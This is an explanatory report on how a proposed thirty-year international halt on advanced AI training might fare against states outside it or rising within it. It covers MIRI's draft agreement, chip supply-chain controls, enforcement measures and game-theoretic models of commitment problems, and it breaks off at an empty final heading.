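# Rising powers and non-signatories outside a decades-long AI halt

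## What an AI halt would ask of states, and who might be outside it

An AI halt is an international ban on training or researching AI beyond a set level, which governments would keep in force until they judged it safe to continue. It is meant to prevent superintelligence (ASI), AI far better than people at all mental tasks, for as long as nobody knows how to make it safe. No such halt exists. Some advocates think one might have to last about thirty years, long enough for the ranking of countries to change a good deal. In 1996, for example, China's economy was smaller than Italy's. Over such a period, some states might never join, some might leave, and some that could not have built dangerous AI at the start might learn how.

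### What the draft agreement forbids

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a full draft of such a ban, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition of states that join the halt and enforce it. The coalition would control AI mainly through compute, the computing work and hardware used to train and run it. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer.

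Anyone could do a training run below 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to report the run in advance, hand over the code and give inspectors supervised access to the data. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve such a run, and the coalition's technical staff could pause it if the results alarmed them. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be banned, except under special permits for things like medical systems. Further training of a model that existed when the halt began would have a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP.

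These ceilings are low compared with the compute used to train existing models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and about thirty models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025. States could keep using the models they already had, but nobody could train another on that scale.

Outsiders cannot easily count the operations in a data center, so the draft also limits hardware. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (each the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip) would have to move to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. At full speed they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. In practice it would take longer, since chips rarely train at full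 speed. An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would give each state 120 days to find its clusters and move them.

Limits on compute would weaken over time if research carried on as before, because algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same ability with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, inspectors would have to watch clusters a third as large every year, and eventually home computers. So the draft also restricts research on more efficient training methods, on training spread across many sites, and on designing and making faster AI chips. Work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands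 or tens of thousands of people are able to contribute to the restricted research, which they think is few enough for governments to keep track of.

They believe these measures would have been enough to prevent ASI if states had adopted them in 2025, but are less sure about later adoption. They write that once an AI can do much of the work of AI research, states would also have to control the running of AI, with more intrusive inspections.

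### Why some want thirty years

Scher and colleagues ask for a halt of "potentially decades" but don't give an exact length. Nobody knows how hard alignment is (the problem of making an AI reliably pursue what people intend), so a five-year pause might be too short, and governments can end a long halt early. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence only until 2040, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026).

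The thirty-year figure comes from one plan for using the time, which is to raise a generation of people intelligent enough to solve alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), defend the idea on the book's website under the question *Why would making humans smarter help?* They think scientists lack a solution to alignment and are bad at telling a real solution from a false one, as alchemists were with gold. They argue that people one or two steps beyond Einstein might see their own errors better and, unlike an AI built for the task, would start with ordinary human motives. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether this would work, and they want other approaches funded too. But they insist that AI development has to stop first, because the new researchers could not win a race against the AI companies.

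TsviBT (2026) argues for carrying out such a plan through "reprogenetics", the genetic selection or editing of embryos and the cells that form them. The essay, *FAQ*, is about whether dangerous AI will arrive too soon for the plan. The steps happen in sequence, and the years for each are rough guesses.

The technology has to be developed first. Fertility clinics can already test embryos and choose among them, but they have only a few to choose from. TsviBT wants to make egg and sperm cells from stem cells, which would allow several rounds of selection or many edits at once. TsviBT thinks existing genetic data is probably good enough, but the stem-cell biology is still missing. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* guessed that this was five to eight years off, though that is an enthusiast's estimate. Researchers who modeled the effects of editing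 many genes in an embryo called the technique "feasible in the next three decades", according to *should you wait to have kids*, from the investment firm Lux Capital.

The children then have to grow up, for which TsviBT allows at least 15 or 20 years. A critic commenting on another post about the idea, *new cause area human intelligence amplification*, estimated that such a child would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. This seems more realistic, since a researcher also needs scientific training.

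Adding five to eight years to 20 to 25 gives 25 to 33 years, which is where the thirty-year figure comes from. The first enhanced researchers would only start work at that point, and Yudkowsky and Soares think they would then need more years or decades. If the technology took three decades to arrive, the first researchers would start after fifty years or more. Thirty years is therefore close to the shortest halt this plan could need.

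Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and TsviBT would prefer it if it worked. But there is no large body of data on what makes an adult brain more intelligent, and each experiment would take months or years. TsviBT expects the effort to take decades too, unless a government funds it on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The same essay uses an illustrative 5 percent chance each year that AI able to take over the world arrives. At that rate, the chance of getting through thirty years without such AI is 0.95^30, or about 21 percent, so the plan depends heavily on a halt that lasts.

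### Who might be outside

An outside state is any state that the halt does not bind. The simplest case is a state that never joins, which is a holdout if the coalition asked it to join and it refused. Scher and colleagues expect few holdouts because they think the United States and China together could attract nearly every other country. A state that does not sign may still be bound in practice. Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's AI chips, does not belong to the main nuclear treaty, but it admits nuclear inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the inspection agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

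A state can also join and later leave. The draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the coalition could act to ensure that the departing state kept no means of building ASI. The state would have a duty to cooperate, but a state leaving to build ASI would have a strong incentive not to.

Other states will become able to build frontier AI only after the halt begins, and some could do so early. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China stopped together without binding anyone else, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The states most likely to become newly capable are middle powers, which are states other than the United States and China with real economic or technical weight.

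A newly capable state may well already belong to the coalition. It may have signed when it was weak and had little to give up, on terms the strong states wrote. Under the MIRI draft, an Executive Council runs the agreement, and the council's only initial members, the United States and China, each have a veto. A country that accepts this arrangement as a minor power may find it much less attractive twenty years later, when it has a large chip industry. It could ask for better terms and leave the halt if it did not get them.

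This discussion concerns states that are openly outside the halt, where detection is only the first difficulty. It sets aside states that join and then cheat by running a secret project, because they raise the separate problem of how well inspectors and intelligence agencies can detect hidden work.

### The nuclear precedent

The closest existing model is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970 and extended indefinitely in 1995. MIRI modeled the preamble and first article of its draft agreement on it. Article IX of the NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states met that definition: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, however powerful it later becomes.

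The two groups made a bargain. In Article I the nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states get them. In Article II the other states promise not to acquire them, and in Article III they accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to try to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. In return, Article IV recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the states that have it to help share it. Article VI obliges every party to negotiate in good faith toward nuclear disarmament, an obligation that in practice falls on the five nuclear-weapon states. It sets no deadline, and all five still have nuclear arsenals.

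That last promise is a long-standing source of grievance. The treaty's parties meet to review it about every five years, and the 2026 meeting was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The last attempt at a text failed because of disagreement over Iran. Afterwards Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, told the nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to count on others' restraint while neglecting their own obligations.

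Membership in the NPT is nonetheless close to universal, at 191 states. Four nuclear-armed states are outside it: India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, and North Korea, which joined and then announced its withdrawal. (Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.) Scher and colleagues accept the common view that the NPT has kept the number of nuclear-armed states lower than it would otherwise have been. They hold an AI halt to a stricter standard because they consider a single ASI built by a non-signatory comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If they are right, a halt would fail as soon as one state outside it built ASI, whereas the NPT can still count as a success with four nuclear-armed states outside it after half a century.

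The halt also differs from the NPT in that it would exempt no states from its ban. The United States and China would give up ASI along with everyone else, though they would keep their vetoes and the strong models they already have.

### Where governments stand, and three views of what would happen

By December 2026 governments were nowhere near a halt. In September the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI's risks and a channel for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). But at a meeting in Shenzhen in November, President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi called for human control of the technology, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced one understanding from that meeting,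 that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This understanding places no limit on AI training.

There are three views of how a halt, if the two countries ever agreed on one, would fare against outside states over thirty years. One is that a coalition controlling the supply of AI chips could contain those states, since nobody can train a frontier model without chips that very few companies know how to make. Another is that the halt would fail as power shifted, because a rising state cannot credibly promise to keep terms it will later be strong enough to break, and its rivals know this from the start. The third is that restraint can last that long, but only if weaker and rising states get terms they consider fair and still consider them fair as they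 grow.

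## The view that a coalition controlling AI chips can contain outside states

The view that chip controls could contain outside states comes mainly from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft agreement. In November 2025, a week after releasing the draft, the team addressed the common objection that countries outside the halt would carry on and overtake the ones inside, and that governments that foresaw this would never agree to stop. It replied that a halt can work without every country in it, as long as the coalition controls the production of advanced chips and includes the countries that own most of these chips.

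### The harm outside states could do

An outside state that built ASI would end the halt at once, but MIRI also lists ways outside states could damage the halt without building ASI.

Some of the harm is expense, because the coalition would have to watch every outside state, including those with no interest in ASI. In the early years, a few members would be paying to watch many outsiders, which would discourage others from joining. MIRI expects small countries to be the most reluctant, because the costs would be large relative to their economies and they have little intelligence capacity of their own.

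Outside states would also give members a way to cheat. A government could sign the agreement and secretly move its banned research to a country with no inspectors, and other members would have to worry about this even if no one did it. Researchers might also move on their own. Few people can advance frontier AI, so MIRI thinks a handful of them could make a large difference to a program abroad.

It would be more dangerous if an outside state raced to build superintelligence, betting that it could finish before anyone stopped it. Other countries would probably try to sabotage the project. But a coalition member with its own chips might leave the halt and start racing too if it doubted that sabotage would work. An outside state could therefore break up the coalition even if it never built superintelligence.

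Slower work outside the coalition could also do damage. If researchers there kept improving chips and training methods, the coalition's limits on compute would become less effective. An outside state might train a model more capable than any in the coalition. Running such a model could itself be dangerous, but the draft mostly controls training.

The remaining harms are commercial. Firms in outside states would not have to pay for inspections or safety rules, so they could undercut coalition firms, which would then lobby their governments against joining. Firms in outside states would also lobby against joining, because they could make huge profits by working close to ASI and would not have to pay for the damage if it killed everyone. MIRI worries that more responsible firms would become reluctant too if they had to compete with them.

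### Why a halt by two countries would not be enough

Scher and colleagues argue that a partial halt delays frontier AI only until the best developer outside it catches up with the leaders. They estimate that this would take about six months if the United States stopped alone, and a couple of years if China stopped too. Their plan needs thirty years, so they conclude that every country must either join the halt or be deprived of the means to build frontier AI.

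Both figures are rough. They rest on 2025 data from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and Scher and colleagues left them unchanged in the paper's 2026 conference version. They also measure only how long a rival would need to match the leader's present models. Nobody knows how much longer reaching ASI would then take, so the world might have more than two years. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact number, because even a ten-year lag would end well before enhanced researchers could start work.

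The two-year figure applies if the next developer can keep buying chips, which MIRI's plan aims to prevent.

### How the coalition would deny chips

At most stages of AI chip production, only a few companies can do the work. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design the vast majority of these chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories make all the processors for AI chips, and argued that inspectors could track everything that leaves them.

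A factory needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print circuits that small. These machines use light of very short wavelength to draw the pattern on silicon, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of them. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough that they don't sit idle. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the market for this memory.

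An outside state would have to reproduce all of these stages, since each is of little use without the others. China is trying to do this, but MIRI describes its progress as slow. MIRI thinks that if China, the United States and their close allies were in the coalition, it would be "virtually impossible" for any outside country to make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

That judgment is about today's industry and may not hold for thirty years. Scher and colleagues considered a stricter plan, in which the world would dismantle its AI chips and the factories that make them, and guessed that a country might then need a decade or more to build what it needed for ASI. On that estimate, a rich and determined state could build a chip industry during the halt. But the effort would be hard to hide, and the coalition would have years to respond.

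Under the draft's export rules, members could normally buy AI chips from each other as long as the coalition's technical staff tracked the sale. The United States and China would both have to approve each sale of chip-making machines, even between members, because a country could join, build factories with the machines and then leave with the ability to make chips for years. The coalition would by default deny sales of both AI chips and chip-making machines to outside states. It would also control sales to them of other advanced chips, which the draft defines as anything made with 28-nanometer technology or better. That includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops, so an outside state that assembles its own electronics would need the coalition's permission to buy those processors.

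The later draft goes further than the NPT by limiting what states that never signed may own. The NPT's nuclear-armed members promise only not to help other states get nuclear weapons. The draft keeps a rule from *Article I* of the earlier treaty text in If Anyone Builds It, under which only members may own or operate AI chips and factories that could lead to ASI. According to MIRI's summary, members would not have to enforce this ban themselves, but they would have to help with reasonable measures against outsiders or at least not get in the way.

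Export controls do not affect the chips an outside state already has. MIRI expects that stock to shrink, because chips break down with use and become obsolete. According to the notes on the If Anyone Builds It website, an AI chip typically lasts only a few years. If the state could not buy replacements, it would have few working chips left long before the thirty years were over. But chips become obsolete because companies keep designing better ones, and the halt in MIRI's draft would restrict that research. An outsider's old chips would still wear out, but they would become obsolete more slowly than they do now.

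The early years are more worrying. A thousand H100s cost about $31 million in 2025 and, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about four months. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to pass that scale. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 such chips, but are unsure about one with 1,000. A model trained at that scale with 2025 methods was not dangerous, but better methods would let the same chips produce a stronger one. An outside state could also start from existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers have published many of them for anyone to download.

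For these reasons, MIRI calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join the coalition. It thinks they could be persuaded because most depend heavily on the United States, China or both for trade and technology.

An outside state might instead rent chips inside the coalition over the internet. The draft allows this, but those chips would be subject to the same monitoring as all others. Inspectors at the declared sites could install cameras, measure power use, or rerun samples of the work to check what the operator had reported. They could also slow the connections between chips so that customers could run models but not train large ones. Chips training a large model together have to exchange results constantly, while chips running a finished model exchange far less. Training methods that work over slow connections would weaken this check, and MIRI presented a paper on that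 threat at a workshop in 2026. Scher and colleagues say that if monitoring proved too weak, the coalition could ban outside states from renting its chips, or even from using its AI models online.

### Limits on people and firms

Chip controls would not stop a researcher from carrying knowledge abroad, so the draft adds what MIRI calls "do-not-assist" obligations. Members must not assist, encourage or share research that the coalition has banned, which rules out funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, and supplying chips or tools for it. The obligations still apply when people and firms from member states operate abroad, so an engineer from a member state who joined a banned project in an outside state would risk arrest.

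The list is long so that countries can't split up a project and each deny responsibility. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Every member involved would have to stop its part of the work.

MIRI also wants governments to discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to hostile states. Scher compares this to what governments already do to stop intelligence officers from defecting. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for an outside state to hire. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work for much the same reason. People who reported violations would be offered asylum.

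Controlling AI researchers could become harder over thirty years, even though there are few of them today. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and they report a common belief that only some hundreds are critical to frontier development. But the obligations apply only to members and their own people, so an outside state could train a generation of researchers who had never worked in the coalition. A ban on teaching and publishing would slow this down, but it would not remove what researchers have already published. Scher also warned in August 2025 that tracking people would be much less useful once AIs did most of the research, and AI models have become much stronger since then.

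### What members gain and what outsiders lose

MIRI would rather turn outside states into members than contain them. Members could own and make AI chips under supervision and use the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. Richer members would give poorer ones technical help and share the costs. The founders would pay for much of the early monitoring so that joining later would be cheaper.

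One problem is that the draft lets outside states rent coalition chips, so they get part of the reward for joining without doing so. Banning rentals would make membership more valuable, but it might also push states that stay out to build their own chips.

MIRI also suggests that members ban imports of AI services from outside states, so that firms there could not profit from avoiding the rules. Members would restrict those states' access to the raw materials and other inputs their AI industries need as well.

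Article XII of the draft covers any state or other group that tries to build ASI. The coalition would presume that a developer was trying to do so if it broke the compute limits without the coalition's permission. Members would normally begin with trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, they could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks to sabotage the work, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. In an emergency they could skip the milder steps.

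The draft would let a member use force only if it had credible evidence and the action was necessary and proportionate. The member would have to publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, and it could not use the action to take territory or change a government. It could still act on its own judgment, because the Executive Council would review the action only afterward. Other members would agree not to retaliate, but an outside state under attack would not have agreed to any of these terms.

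Scher thinks the nuclear comparison is too pessimistic in one way. A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over rivals, whereas a misaligned ASI would kill its owner along with everyone else, so a government that understood this would have little reason to defy the coalition. Some governments may not believe this, which is partly why Scher and colleagues include military action.

### How better methods could cancel the advantage

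MIRI concedes that research in outside states could, at the extreme, cancel the coalition's advantage in compute. It adds that this "would take many years of research by a compute-poor rogue state", presumably because researchers need chips to test new ideas.

That may be true, but a thirty-year halt would give them many years. The compute needed for a given ability has been falling quickly, and a month after making this concession, MIRI published an analysis suggesting that, for developers catching up with others, it may fall much faster than many had expected. With most of the world's researchers and chips inside the halt, progress outside would surely be slower than it has been, though nobody knows by how much. Scher and colleagues also worry that an advance, such as an approach to AI that needs far less compute, could arrive with little warning.

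MIRI's first answer is to start early. Scher and colleagues expect that with delay, more chips will spread around the world and the bottlenecks in the supply chain will loosen. An early start would also help against better training methods, because the less efficient training is when the halt begins, the more outsiders have to improve it before a small stock of chips becomes dangerous. But starting early does not stop outside states from making progress after the halt begins.

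MIRI's other answer is to let the coalition tighten its limits. If waiting would be a security risk, the head of the coalition's technical staff could immediately lower the training threshold, reduce the permitted size of a cluster or widen the research ban. The change would expire after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. This could work inside the coalition as long as inspectors could keep up with the smaller clusters.

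Outside states, however, would keep the hardware they already had even if the coalition lowered its threshold. A lower threshold would stop them from using rented coalition chips for newly dangerous work and would give members grounds to act against them sooner. As methods improved, the coalition would have to rely less on denying chips and more on sanctions and force.

### Whether the coalition would stay together

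This view assumes that the United States, China and the chip-making states stay in the coalition for decades. If the Netherlands left, outside states might be able to buy lithography machines, but they would still need factories like TSMC's, a supply of memory and people able to design the chips. China's departure would be far more serious because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, it has its own emerging supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips. After some years, China might be able to supply itself and sell to other outside states.

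American export controls show how hard it is to keep chips from a country that badly wants them. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips since 2022, yet Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of these chips could finish a 10^24 FLOP training run, the largest the halt would normally allow, in about three hours. The coalition should do better because it would track chips from the factory onward and China would help enforce the rules, but it would lose that advantage if China left.

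The draft includes some protection against members leaving. The Executive Council could cap the number of AI chips made each year to keep members from stockpiling them for use after they leave, and a member that withdrew would have to hand over or disable its large clusters. These rules would be easier to enforce against a small member than against the United States or China, which would be the main enforcers.

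Fear of ASI is supposed to keep the United States and China in the coalition. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition, in which former enemies join forces against an urgent threat to all of them. Scher and colleagues likewise envisage a coalition that is "very ASI-concerned". Such fear might well be enough to start a halt. But several governments in Washington and Beijing would have to share it over thirty years, and if the halt worked, none of them would ever have seen an ASI.

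## The view that a halt fails as power shifts between states

A halt could fail even if every government continued to fear ASI. Pessimists expect countries that grow stronger during the thirty years to want different terms. The founding members can foresee this, which could cause the agreement to collapse before any country violates it.

### Why a rising state cannot bind itself

The argument comes from research on the causes of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight. War destroys things that both sides want, so some settlement should always leave both better off than fighting. Fearon found two reasons why sensible leaders might still fail to reach one. States have private information about their own strength and a motive to bluff about it. They also face commitment problems, because a deal may suit both sides today,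 but one of them will later have a reason to break it, and no higher authority can enforce it.

An example with invented numbers shows how a shift in power can lead to war. Suppose two states are arguing over something worth 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of its value. The rising state has a 30 percent chance of winning a war today and will have a 60 percent chance next year. If they fight now, the declining state can expect 70 percent of the remaining 80, or 56 a year, and the rising state can expect 24. Both would do better with a split that gives the declining state 60 and the rising state 40. But next year the rising state could expect 48 a year from a war, so it would no longer accept 40. The declining state would then get at most 52, less than the 56 it could expect from fighting today, so it attacks now if it cares enough about later years.

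Neither state in this example is greedy or mistaken. Fearon stresses that the two sides can understand each other perfectly and agree about who is stronger. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even though it may not expect an attack. In 1914, for instance, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but everyone knew it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

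In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) shows that peace breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. If a war between patient states would destroy a share d of what is at stake, the rising state's chance of winning has to jump by more than d/(1 − d) for peace to break down. In the example, d is 0.2, so the jump has to exceed 25 percentage points, and it was 30. If a war would destroy half or more of what is at stake, no jump is big enough, because a chance of winning can't rise by more than 100 points.

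This result weakens the pessimists' case in one respect, because economic growth usually shifts power slowly. A rise of 30 points over thirty years is one point a year, and the two sides could adjust their deal along the way. Sudden shifts are more dangerous for a halt, and AI might well produce them. For example, a state could finish its first advanced chip factory, or discover a training method that makes a small stock of chips dangerous.

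### When a challenger draws level

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed power transition theory in 1958. He thought that the leading state of an era arranges trade, alliances and institutions to suit itself and its friends, and that a great war is most likely when a challenger unhappy with these arrangements becomes about as strong as the leader.

In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin argued that the international order changes because some states gain power faster than others. In *The Theory of Hegemonic War* (1988), he found the same idea in Thucydides, the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the alarm this caused in Sparta. In the pattern Gilpin describes, other states gather behind the two rivals until a small incident can start a war.

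The record doesn't show that such shifts always end badly. According to *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China* (Kim and Gates, 2015), Organski foresaw China's rise in 1958 but was cautious about predicting a war over it. Dong Sun Lee studied fourteen power shifts among great powers over two centuries and concluded that the risk of war depended mainly on whether the declining state's military strategy was to win by maneuver or by wearing the enemy down.

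Fearon and Organski also disagree about whether a rising state that is content with the existing order is a threat. Organski thinks it poses little threat. If he is right, the founders of a halt could make the halt safer by offering rising states better terms. Fearon argues that even a contented rising state can't bind itself, because its future strength will give it a reason to ask for more. If so, better terms would help only if the founders could keep improving them as fast as the other state grew.

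### What a shift would do to a halt

A middle power might join the halt with no chip industry and have a large one twenty years later. At the start, it could sincerely promise never to use that industry to build frontier AI. But the promise would do little to reassure the other members, because by the time the country could break it, they would have lost much of their power to punish a breach. They might therefore demand in year fifteen, while they were still stronger, that the country stop building chip factories, or they might sabotage the factories.

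A founding member that expected to lose its lead could act first without attacking anybody, by leaving the halt while it was still ahead and trying to build ASI itself. The United States and China would be best placed to do this. The pessimists' case therefore applies to declining members as much as to rising outsiders.

OscarD argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (2025) that the commitment problem creates a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops ASI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes two obstacles to the United States reassuring rivals that it would not abuse powerful AI. The first is that the gains from a decisive advantage could outweigh even a very costly commitment. The second is that a government's intentions might change once it held so much power, so rivals could not rely on its good intentions today. A newly capable state trying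 to reassure the coalition would face both obstacles too.

Members of a halt could try to satisfy a rising state with a larger share of the permitted compute or a seat on the Executive Council, but compute is risky to bargain with because it is itself a source of power. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to give Stalin some tiny islands near Leningrad. One of the main reasons was that the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more. Members of a halt might refuse a reasonable request for chips for the same reason, since each concession would make the next demand harder to resist.

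Fearon also describes how a rising state may choose to limit its own new strength so that others have less reason to attack it. In nineteenth-century Europe, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. Under a halt, a country with a growing chip industry could leave one stage of production in foreign hands, so that the coalition could still cut off its supply. This would make the country's promise more believable, but the country would have to trust the coalition not to abuse that power.

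Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, treats shifts in power between states as a reason to agree on a halt soon. His *The Closing Window* (2026) lists "geopolitical changes" among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. A halt is conceivable today because the United States and China lead in AI and are also the dominant powers, so each could bring in its own allies. If AI development spread to more countries, more governments would have to agree. If the world became more multipolar, with fewer countries clearly aligned with either power, the two could no longer count on getting the others to join. A war between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy impossible, and each side might want stronger AI in order to win.

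Barnett rates such changes as difficult to reverse. They would add to other problems, such as untracked chips and states that refuse inspectors. Barnett recommends that governments let chip-making equipment spread only to countries likely to accept inspections. That would slow the shift in power, but a country the founders had kept from building its own chip industry might well become the dissatisfied challenger Organski described.

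Fearon himself now doubts that AI would shift power as much as this argument requires. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even a state with superintelligence could not reliably escape nuclear retaliation. Its rivals could hide their weapons, disconnect their command systems from outside networks, or smuggle small bombs into its cities. A state that reached advanced AI first could therefore not safely conquer a nuclear-armed one, so getting there first is worth less than many people assume. Fearon says he has no considered view on AIs that act on their own account, so the chapter does not address the main danger that a halt is meant to prevent.

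Powell's formula supports Fearon's point about nuclear-armed states, because a nuclear war would probably destroy more than half of what they were fighting over. Sabotage is much less destructive. If a cyberattack could settle the matter as a war would, and destroyed only 5 percent of what was at stake, a shift in power of a little over 5 percentage points would be enough to make it worthwhile. Karl Mueller points out, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that a government might also attack because it feared a rival was close to a decisive advantage, even if no such advantage was possible.

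### When the threat of punishment is enough

States keep many agreements that no one enforces, because they expect to deal with each other again. A state that cheats gains something now and loses the benefits of cooperation afterward. Game theorists model this as a repeated game. Let R be what a state gets in each period of restraint, T what it gets in the period when it breaks out, and P what it gets in every later period, when the others punish it. The weight on the future is how much the state values the next period compared with the present one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Restraint holds if this weight is at least (T − R)/(T − P).

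With T = 10, R = 6 and P = 2, the weight has to be at least 4/8, or 0.5. Most governments would meet that condition if a period lasted about a year. If the coalition weakens and can no longer do much to a state that breaks out, so that P rises to 5, the required weight becomes 4/5, or 0.8. The state now needs to be much more patient, even though its character and its gain from breaking out haven't changed. If it also became unhappy with its terms and R fell to 5, no weight below 1 would be enough.

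How quickly other states punish a breakout also matters. If a government values each year at 90 percent of the year before and expects punishment within a year, its weight on the future is 0.9. That is above the 0.8 threshold, so it holds back. If punishment takes three years, the weight is 0.9^3, or about 0.73, and it breaks out. Doubts about the halt have a similar effect. If the same government thought there was a 15 percent chance each year that the halt would collapse anyway, it would value the next year at only 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77, which is also below the threshold. A widespread belief that the halt was failing could therefore be enough to end it.

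*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the time to respond to a violation might shrink during a pause. A follower starts six months behind a leader and makes most of its progress by learning from the leader's work. When the leader stops, there is less left to learn, so the follower would need twelve months to catch up if it secretly carried on. But in the model, both countries keep adding compute during the pause, doubling it every six months. After two years, the follower could catch up in under six months.

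In Gan's example, the agreement lasts 18.9 months. By then, the catch-up time has fallen to about seven months, and below that the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs more than the pause is worth to at least one of the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up at the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

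Thirty years is 360 months, so these results look very bad for a long halt. But Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and MIRI's draft would allow the coalition to cap chip production, which would delay a rival's catch-up or perhaps prevent it. Better training methods or a rival's own chip industry could still shorten the catch-up time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly warns that an agreement relying only on verification would become unstable if major states thought a sudden breakout was plausible.

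A deeper problem with applying a repeated game to ASI is that the formula assumes the other states will still be able to punish the one that broke out. Fearon compares some conflicts to two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back, although both prefer peace to a gunfight. Expecting to meet again does not restrain them, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate. A state that built an ASI it could control might likewise never face punishment. So the threat of punishment may work well against the steps that lead to ASI, such as building a large cluster, but only if the coalition acts before the last step.

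### How the risk adds up

Even a small yearly risk becomes large over thirty years. Suppose that each outside state able to build ASI has a 1 percent chance each year of trying to build it, independently of the others, and that any attempt ends the halt. With one such state, the halt has a 0.99^30, or about 74 percent, chance of lasting thirty years. With five, the chance falls to 0.99^150, or about 22 percent. For a halt with five such states to have a 90 percent chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk from each would have to be about 0.07 percent, or 1 in 1,400.

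The 1 percent is only an illustration, since nobody has the data to estimate it. The risks are also probably not independent, because a war, a cheap new training method or a split in the coalition could tempt several states at once. If all five always made their dash in the same year or not at all, the halt's chance of lasting would be 74 percent, the same as with one outsider. The true chance might lie between the two figures, but a shared cause would probably also raise the risk from each state above 1 percent.

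The calculation also assumes that every dash succeeds. If the coalition could stop four out of five, the halt's chance of lasting thirty years with five outsiders would rise from 22 percent to 74 percent. The calculation holds the number of capable outsiders fixed, but that number might start near zero and grow as chips and methods spread. The most dangerous years would then come late, when enhanced researchers might be close to starting work.

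### Whether a state would gain by building first

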